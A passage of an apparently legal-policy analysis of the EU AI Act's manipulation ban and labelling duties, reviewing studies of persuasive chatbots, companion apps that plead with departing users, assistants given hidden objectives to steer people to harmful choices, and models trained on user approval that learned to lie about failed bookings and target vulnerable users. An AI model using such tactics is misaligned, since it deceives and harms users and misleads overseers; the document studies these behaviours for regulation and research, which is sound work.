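| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A lighter duty for evident art and satire |
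| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

*AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives the August date for labelling content, and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December for marking AI output. The extra time is probably for systems already on the market before August, for which the Commission had proposed a transition period. Fines can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*), which is less than half the maximum for breaking the ban.

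If the tram campaign built its bus driver persona to reply to people automatically, it would have to disclose that they were talking to an AI. It could not claim this was obvious after working to disguise it. But if forty campaign workers each pasted AI-written comments into their own accounts, the campaign could argue that no AI system was interacting directly with anyone. It could also argue that it didn't have to label the comments as AI-generated, because a human had reviewed each one and the campaign took editorial responsibility. It might therefore escape both duties.

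Failing to label a deepfake can break the labelling rule, and the Commission notes in paragraph 56 of the guidelines that it may also be a deceptive technique under the ban. Disclosure makes deception less likely, according to paragraph 72, but the Commission concedes in footnote 63 that a label may not be enough.

### What a label changes

The evidence supports the footnote. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies and attributed it to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the attribution did not significantly change this effect. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so a label would have given many of them new information.

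Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it, and a regulator should care more about whether they change their minds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in live conversations in July 2026, a few days before Article 50 began to apply. Their 1,500 British participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot under three conditions:

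- Without a label, it moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- With a prominent AI label, it moved them by 13.1 points.
- With the label and a notice that revealed its persuasive aim and its instructions, it moved them by 6.3 points.

The plain label gave participants almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The notice did add information, and it made participants argue back more and judge the campaign's methods more harshly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) likewise found that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased. People's beliefs about a chatbot's motives seem to matter more than whether they know it is a chatbot.

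A chatbot that makes a full argument is therefore more persuasive when it hides its aim, though a company that has to keep the aim hidden for weeks can make little argument at all. The result also gives an authority some evidence of causation, because the same chatbot was only half as persuasive once people knew its purpose. But the result is an average across 60 issues that the researchers chose because opinions on them move easily, so an authority cannot infer from it what any particular voter would have done.

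None of these experiments gave the AI an invented life story. An AI label beneath the survivor's account on r/changemyview would probably have mattered a great deal, because readers would have known that the events never happened to the writer. Labels are likely to help most when an argument depends on who is speaking, and least when people already know that a chatbot is giving them statistics.

A label that identifies a chatbot as AI can still be useful if it doesn't make the chatbot less persuasive. There is no reason to want people to resist a good argument, and the label lets them decide whether to debate a machine at all. But a company should not be able to cite the label as proof that its users made an informed decision, because they may know they are talking to a chatbot without knowing that a political party is paying for the opinions it expresses.

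Disclosing the aim works better, but Article 50 does not require it. The Commission's non-binding account of lawful persuasion comes closer to doing so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look instead to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor. They measured how far opinions moved, but not whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones, so the notice may have weakened good arguments along with bad ones. The notice also depends on the deployer's honesty, and a campaign whose chatbot poses as a bus driver is unlikely to disclose its aim voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

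## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

A companion app offers its users an artificial friend, partner or confidant. If a user says goodbye and the chatbot replies with a plea to stay, the user reads the plea, usually knows that software wrote it, and can see its purpose. The ban may still apply, because recital 29 also covers people who notice a technique but cannot resist it. Companion apps are a test case for that idea, and they also raise the question of how to count a harm that is trivial each time but recurs for a year.

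### What the apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. A farewell is useful to a company because it shows that a user is about to leave but is still reading. Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay.

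The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, so a companion can evidently work without them. The apps' replies were real, but the 1,200 "real farewells" mentioned in the paper's abstract came from GPT-4o.

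On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the clinging replies may come from characters written to be possessive. A user who chooses such a character may want to hear that they cannot leave. This makes the audit weaker evidence of what the companies intended.

### How long people stayed

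In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a ready-made farewell and randomly varied Jessie's reply. Afterwards, participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table combines the results with those of the audit. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

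| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Average messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Suggestion that the chatbot will suffer | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
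| Hint at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people longer. The hint, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say, worked best and raised the number of messages more than 14-fold. The increase is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly wrote anything more. Even the hint kept people for less than two minutes on average.

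The participants also said goodbye only because they were instructed to. The experiment therefore shows that the replies prolong a conversation, but it is weaker evidence that they overcome a real wish to end it. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who got a neutral farewell.

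### People who saw through it

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some objected, and one called Jessie a "weirdo", but more were polite, even when Jessie claimed to need them. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out by some of the more aggressive replies.

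Recognising the tactic seems to help users resist it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Anger led some people to send more messages because they wrote back to complain, but it did not explain why people stayed longer.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 when the chatbot pretended to hold the user back, 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the hint. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it did not make them more likely to say they would quit the app. The hint also keeps people chatting longest, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason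 to use it.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that these tactics match the AI Act's "subliminal" manipulative techniques. That is doubtful under the narrow definition, because users can read every word. The tactics fit the category of purposeful manipulation better, since they exploit curiosity, guilt and good manners. But the experiments provide little evidence that an ordinary adult who sees through such a reply is unable to leave. An authority that relied on recital 29 would need evidence about people who had grown attached to a companion. The experiments don't provide it, because 15 minutes with Jessie is too short for users to become attached.

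### How a chatbot creates attachment

*Tool or Companion?*, which draws on psychiatry and network science, traces emotional reliance to simulated empathy and to designs that suggest personality and warmth. People react socially to human-like speech even when they know a machine produced it. One participant in the farewell study reassured the chatbot Jessie that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

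Simulated feelings can also make users feel responsible for a chatbot. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, summarises an argument by De Freitas that this happens because companions appear to need care as well as give it. Some chatbots also make false claims about what they are. Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, asked several whether they were human. A Character.ai chatbot said it was, and one on the app Nastia said it was not quite human but felt "very much alive". Even if an app displays a notice that its characters are AI, a lonely user who has talked to one every night may give more weight to what the character tells them.

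A chatbot's memory makes the relationship feel personal. Replika's operator, Luka, told Italy's data protection authority that its records could include a user's profile, interests and topics of conversation (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). A companion that remembers a user's divorce is harder to give up than one the user has to tell again. It is also available at any hour and has no problems of its own unless it is designed to have them.

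*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ease is itself a risk. Human relationships involve misunderstandings, repair and possible loss, and someone used to a companion without any of these may find other people harder to live with. This is a theoretical argument, and testing it would require following people for a long time.

### What is known about loneliness and dependence

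The best experimental evidence on loneliness favours companion apps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and others, 2025), which the farewell study builds on, found that talking to a companion made people feel less lonely, largely because they felt heard. In one part of that work, 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people come to depend on the companion.

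In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues report a longer trial, run with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, and followed them for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT is not a companion app.

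Most evidence about severe harm comes from people who have already suffered it. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of such users' conversations, in which chatbots flattered them or agreed too readily in more than 70% of messages. The analysis has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often chatbots cause harm or whether the same people would have fared better without them. Experiments on flattery come closer to showing a cause. Ifländer and colleagues cite findings that a flattering chatbot makes people more certain they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it. That could damage friendships over time, but a single conversation cannot show whether it does.

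### Two companion apps in the guidelines

The European Commission describes two companion apps in its guidelines. The app in paragraph 88 imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings. It makes users emotionally dependent, encourages "addiction-like behaviour" and may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The app in paragraph 134 also has a human-like design and uses affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotion) to increase engagement. The Commission considers this app unlikely to cause significant harm because it avoids other manipulative practices that would probably lead to serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

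Both apps seem human and hold people's attention, but they differ in what else they do to keep users and in what happens to those users. As a guide for companies, this is close to circular, since the second app is harmless largely because the Commission assumes that it does no serious harm. But the word "other" is helpful because it means authorities should look for specific practices beyond the human-like design. A plea to a user who is trying to leave is an obvious candidate.

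An authority would first need to know why the chatbot replies as it does. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the replies came from the developers' instructions, from training or from something nobody had planned. Written instructions to discourage users from leaving would answer this, and training records could also help. Luka told the Italian authority that it refined Replika's model using reactions such as "like" and "love" and short extracts from the conversations. If users often reward affectionate pleas with "love", a model trained this way could learn to produce them without being instructed to. The Commission's guidelines cover manipulation that a system learns, so the company could not defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote the pleas.

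The authority would also need evidence of what happens to users. The company's logs would show how often users say goodbye and then stay, how late they stay, and whether a small group accounts for most of the time spent chatting. Reports of distress and the results of internal tests would show what the company knew.

The Commission takes a stricter view when children are involved. Paragraph 116 describes a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of relationships. This example falls under Article 5(1)(b), which does not cover adults whose only vulnerability is loneliness.

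### One user, after an evening and after a year

Suppose a 41-year-old man who lives alone has used a companion app for a month. At 11:30 one night he types that he is going to bed. The companion replies that it has been saving something to tell him, and later that it hates being alone at night. He logs off 40 minutes after saying he was going to bed. That is far longer than people stayed with Jessie, but he has a month of shared history with his companion.

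He knows that he is talking to software and can see that its replies are meant to keep him in the conversation. He does not know whether the company designed them to do this, or that thousands of other users get much the same plea when they say goodnight. The first reply may also be deceptive if the chatbot never had anything to tell him.

The decision that changed is easy to identify because he had said goodbye, which shows that he intended to leave. The company could object that people often say goodbye without quite meaning it. It could also argue, probably correctly on this first evening, that he was free to close the app. He was curious and a little sorry for the companion, but nothing suggests that he couldn't stop. He lost 40 minutes of sleep, which is not significant harm.

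Suppose the same thing happens on 300 nights in a year, for a total of 200 hours. He is tired at work and has stopped meeting friends in the evening because the companion seems hurt when he is out. He has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it both times. In the spring, his doctor diagnoses him with depression.

Each reply is as mild as those on the first evening, so an inspector who read only one conversation would find little to object to. Ifländer and colleagues criticize safety tests that examine one answer at a time for the same reason. But under paragraph 92 of the guidelines, even brief, reversible effects can become significant if they occur frequently. A year of lost sleep and isolation followed by depression could reach the threshold.

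His failed attempts to quit are also better evidence that he cannot resist than anything that happened on the first night. But he understands what the app is doing, so the authority would have to persuade a court that an informed decision must also be free, as in the case of the father's guilt trip. The authority could also argue that he never understood how the replies would affect him over a year.

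Causation is the hardest part to prove. The man was already alone when he installed the app, and his depression may have caused the late nights rather than resulted from them. A comparison between users would help. Suppose that for six months the company gave half its users neutral farewells and the other half pleas to stay, and that 3% of the first group and 5% of the second regularly stayed up past two in the morning. The pleas then probably caused about two in five of the late-night cases in the second group. That would not prove that this man was one of them, or that the late nights made anyone ill. But paragraph 84 mentions addiction-like behaviour as a case in which the timing of the harm does not matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely, so an authority with good evidence that the behaviour leads to harm would not have to wait for a diagnosis.

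The company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, because its own logs show a customer saying goodbye at 11:30 p.m. and staying until after midnight, night after night. It could also fix the problem easily by having the companion wish him goodnight when he says goodbye.

### What regulators and courts have done

Regulators in Europe have so far acted against companion apps under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the chatbot gave answers unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka blocked access from Italy. In June the authority suspended the order on several conditions, including an age check and a way to report inappropriate replies.

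Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, announced a fine of EUR 5 million against Luka, the company behind Replika. The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age check it introduced later was still deficient. None of these findings concerns emotional dependence. The authority also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model.

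Luka appealed the fine. The authority's website still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026, and a brief search in early December found no later ruling. The fine may be overturned. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the same authority's EUR 15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). PPC Land expects the ruling to affect how regulators handle cross-border cases. Luka may make a cross-border argument, since it told the authority that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

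Italy fined Character.AI's operator EUR 158,000 on 3 July 2026, a date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the reasons included poor information for users, a late assessment of data protection risks and weak safeguards for minors.

American cases come closer to the harm the EU's ban targets. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms. Because those five cases were settled, no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on companion chatbots, and California's lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator.

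## Experiments with chatbots that are told or trained to steer people

In a real case, an authority has to infer a chatbot's objective from its instructions, logs and training records. Researchers can instead write the hidden objective themselves, randomly assign people to chatbots with or without it, and compare those people's choices. Such experiments come closer to the ban's conditions than studies of political persuasion or of how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye, because they cover choices about money and health.

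### Assistants with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people take advice from one of three assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

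Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that did not exist, one that went over budget by including features nobody had asked for, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

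The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second assistant had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of eleven tactics from research on manipulation, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
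|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another. The table's purchase figures match the paper's detailed results but differ slightly from those in its abstract.

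The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to steer people, which slightly overstates the result, because they also told the assistant without the list to consider the user's personality and weak points before each reply. The neutral assistant was trying to give good advice, so the gap between its group and the other two combines the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice. No group talked to an assistant that openly declared its objective, so the experiment can't show how much hiding the objective contributed.

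Few participants seem to have suspected an ulterior motive. In comments on the purchases, 13.2% of those with the second assistant and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of one. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.8%. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Most participants still called the assistants helpful.

The third assistant mainly made the harmful option sound pleasant. It invented information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems, so an authority that looked only for false statements would miss most of what it did.

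These results fit the ban's conditions on technique and distortion better than any others so far, but they provide no evidence of significant harm, because the participants were choosing for an imaginary user and bought nothing. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, for good ethical reasons, so the experiment did not include some of the people such an assistant could hurt most.

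### Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers ran three experiments in each country, one about a public policy, one about dividing an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, and one about choosing between two food supplements.

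Participants stated a preference on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and stated their preference again. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
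- The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments and had no chatbot.

Participants could then sign a petition, or use part of a small bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. They learned at the end that the campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

| Outcome | Instructions to manipulate | Hidden goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
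| Investment: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial from the bonus | 11% | 10% | 10% |

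The switching percentages cover only people who had first leaned the other way. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.

Because the cards were one-sided too, the comparison shows how much more a conversation influenced people than biased text did. The chatbot was much more effective than the cards on investments but had no consistent advantage on health. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safety training kept it close to its script. The health cards also worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

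The investment experiment shows that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change financial choices, but it doesn't show that the new choices were worse. Gemini promoted the safe fund to some participants and the risky one to others, so persuading someone to choose the safe fund counted as a success. Investing the bonus also counted, regardless of which fund the participant had chosen.

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the three countries is in the EU, and an authority that must consider the average person in a targeted group could not simply adopt these figures.

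### Frequent manipulation and effective manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and social pressure. They had another language model check the public policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a hidden goal.

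More than three times as many replies contained a cue, yet the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. Instructions to manipulate did affect which supplement people preferred, but the researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so they can't attribute that effect to the cues.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and causation may partly run in the opposite direction, since Gemini might have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

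The count of manipulative replies is also uncertain. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult ones it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. On such examples, experts agreed only weakly with the model and agreed with the ordinary raters no better than chance. A company could use these figures to challenge an authority whose case rested on that count.

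Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in everyday advice. They had 1,035 British and American participants discuss a practical question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling a product or making the user dependent, while others had a beneficial one or none. The researchers applied nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion.

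Only the general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Scores for truthfulness, fairness and specific tactics did not correlate with belief change. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so a tactic might still have effects that appear later.

An authority enforcing the ban therefore needs separate evidence of the technique and of its effect. A transcript full of appeals to guilt and false urgency helps to prove that a system used manipulative techniques, but it is weak evidence that they changed anyone's decision. A transcript with few recognisable tactics is also weak evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

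### Learning from users' approval

A chatbot can learn a manipulative objective even if nobody gives it one. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if similar replies earned a high score. If the score comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, training rewards any reply that gets a thumbs-up, whether it is good advice, flattery or a lie that the user can't detect.

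In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

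Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned harmful ways to please people. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and gave honest answers bad ratings. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.

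The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users willing to reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else normal advice. Training favours this because it slightly raises total approval without lowering approval from other users. Suppose that out of 100 users, two approve of a harmful answer 90% of the time and of an honest one 20% of the time, while the other 98 approve of an honest answer 60% of the time. Giving everyone honest answers would earn 59.2 approvals on average, while giving harmful answers only to those two would earn 60.6.

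The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data to the training material did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking test the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

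The experiment shows that training on users' approval can produce such behaviour, but it can't show how often commercial chatbots learn it, since these users were simulated and the models were small by current standards. A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. But it had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause, and the model flattered users in general rather than singling out vulnerable ones.

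Akbulut and colleagues' experiment provides newer evidence of unrequested manipulation by a much more capable model, Gemini. Gemini used manipulative cues when given only a hidden goal, even though its instructions forbade deception. In additional conversations with simulated users, it did so in 22.3% of its replies, compared with 1.9% when it only had to help the user decide. The experiment does not show whether Gemini learned these tactics from text or from people's ratings.

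### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The European Commission's guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) when they say that a system may learn to manipulate people from its training data. The paper describes manipulation along four axes, and each relates differently to the ban.

| Axis | Question | Counterpart in the ban |
|---|---|---|
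| Incentive | Does influencing people raise the system's score in training? | None in the Act, but the guidelines treat gain as a sign of manipulation |
| Intent | Does the system influence people systematically to reach a goal, or by chance? | "Purposefully"; the distorted behaviour itself may be unintended |
| Covertness | How far are people unaware of the influence? | Required only for subliminal techniques |
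| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been? | Required, and the harm must be significant |

Researchers can find a system's incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. Suppose a video service rewards its software for watch time. The software recommends a long series, viewers who have spent hours on it feel reluctant to stop, and watch time rises. In the diagram, the path from the recommendation to the reward runs through the viewers' reluctance, so the software has an incentive to create that reluctance.

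An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A chatbot can also manipulate without an incentive, for example by copying a guilt trip from its training text. But incentives are useful to regulators because a company can change them. For instance, it could rely more on feedback from paid reviewers than from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge it, so it cannot learn to exploit that person's weaknesses.

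Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about consciousness and does not relieve designers of responsibility. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a chatbot through the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Foreseeability suits the ban better than a theory of how machines think, since authorities must already consider it when they assess harm.

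Covertness is hard to measure by asking people. They may misunderstand how a system works, and a question about whether it influenced them can prompt them to answer yes.

To tell whether a system has harmed people, researchers try to estimate how they would have changed without it and compare that with how they did change. Comparing people before and after they use the system is a poor test because people change anyway, and a change the system causes can be for the better, as when a news service corrects a mistaken belief.

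### Telling learned manipulation from accidents

The booking assistant closely fits paragraph 73 of the guidelines, which covers deception that no human intended, because it learned to deceive users just from being trained to do well at its task. The exception in paragraph 69 for "merely incidental" manipulation is harder to apply because it depends partly on the company's safeguards. That is an odd way to decide whether a technique is purposeful, since safeguards can limit the harm but don't change how the behaviour arose.

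An authority could start by checking whether the behaviour follows a pattern. Williams and colleagues showed their model the same user twice, changing only the description of the user's character. An inspector could do this with 1,000 pairs of conversations. If the chatbot encouraged a relapse into drinking in 300 conversations with users who seemed dependent and in 5 with users who seemed independent, the difference could not plausibly be an accident.

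The inspector could also check how a chatbot responds when a tactic stops working. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system seems to be planning if it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over someone. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that an offer is about to end, and the customer replies that pressure puts them off. If the chatbot regularly switches to flattery and keeps promoting the same product, it is probably pursuing the sale rather than repeating a stock phrase.

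Training records can show where a model's manipulative behaviour came from. If an early version rarely manipulated users, later versions did so more often, and the manipulative replies had received higher ratings, then the model learned the behaviour from the company's training.

Companies are likely to offer some evidence that deserves less weight. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety data improved the scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. When asked to write out reasons for their answers, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Those reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so a company can't use them to defend the model's behaviour.

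Reading a few logs isn't enough either. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, an inspector who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing no manipulation. The inspector would do better to look for users who seem dependent or easily led and compare their conversations with everyone else's.

The hardest cases involve a company that asks for persuasion but not manipulation. For example, it might tell a chatbot to sell a particular fund without lying, then find that one reply in eleven plays on fear or guilt. If the chatbot rarely used such tactics without a sales target, as the simulated Gemini conversations suggest, the target probably produced them. The company could cite its ban on lying as a safeguard, but it would be a weak one, since a chatbot can frighten or shame a customer without saying anything false.

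### How many decisions the technique caused

Suppose 100 savers talk to an ordinary chatbot and 100 others, assigned at random, talk to one that uses a manipulative technique. In the first group, 30 choose a harmful investment, and in the second, 42 do. If the technique puts nobody off, about 30 of those 42 savers would have made the same choice anyway, and the other 12 made it because of the technique. That is 12 in 42, or 29%. In general, the share is

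(rate with the technique − rate without it) / rate with the technique

The technique might also put some people off. If five savers who would otherwise have chosen the investment find the chatbot pushy and decline, only 25 of the 42 who chose it would have done so anyway, and the technique caused the other 17 choices. So 12 is the minimum number of choices the technique caused, provided that the two groups are comparable. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but the same percentage-point gap would almost never arise by chance with 1,000 in each.

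Nobody can tell which savers the technique influenced. If one of the 42 sued for compensation with no other evidence, the minimum estimate of the chance that the technique caused that person's choice would be 29%. A court that required causation to be more likely than not would need more evidence, such as a conversation in which the saver had first rejected the investment. The minimum estimate would pass 50% only if the technique more than doubled the rate, from 30% to over 60%.

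Even the strong effects in the experiments don't always reach that level. In Google's investment test, 65% of people switched to the promoted fund after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate them, compared with 35% of those who read the cards, so the conversation accounts for at least 46% of the switches. In the purchasing decisions in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, about 85% of choices made with the second assistant were harmful, compared with 52% with the neutral one. That difference equals 39% of the harmful choices made with the second assistant.

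Under paragraphs 80 and 84 of the guidelines, a likely effect is enough, without proof that a particular individual was affected. A rise from 30% to 42% in a large randomised test would be strong evidence of a likely effect.

The test would still not prove that the technique impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because a chatbot that accurately explained an investment's advantages might also persuade 12 more people in 100 to buy it. To show distortion, the authority would have to establish what the savers misunderstood or why they could not weigh the information properly.

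No ethical experiment can show the last step, that the decision leads to significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues put only a few dollars at stake for this reason. An authority would have to combine experimental evidence that the technique changes decisions with records of how such decisions harmed real customers.

### What developers have to test

The AI Act also addresses manipulation through its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the EU in 2025. For the most advanced models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

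The Code addresses the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers who sign it commit to assessing this risk, keeping it at an acceptable level and reporting to the AI Office. The ban can apply to a chatbot that causes one person to lose their savings, which would hardly count as a systemic risk. A model that could shift millions of votes poses the kind of risk the Code addresses, even though changed votes may not be significant harm under the ban.

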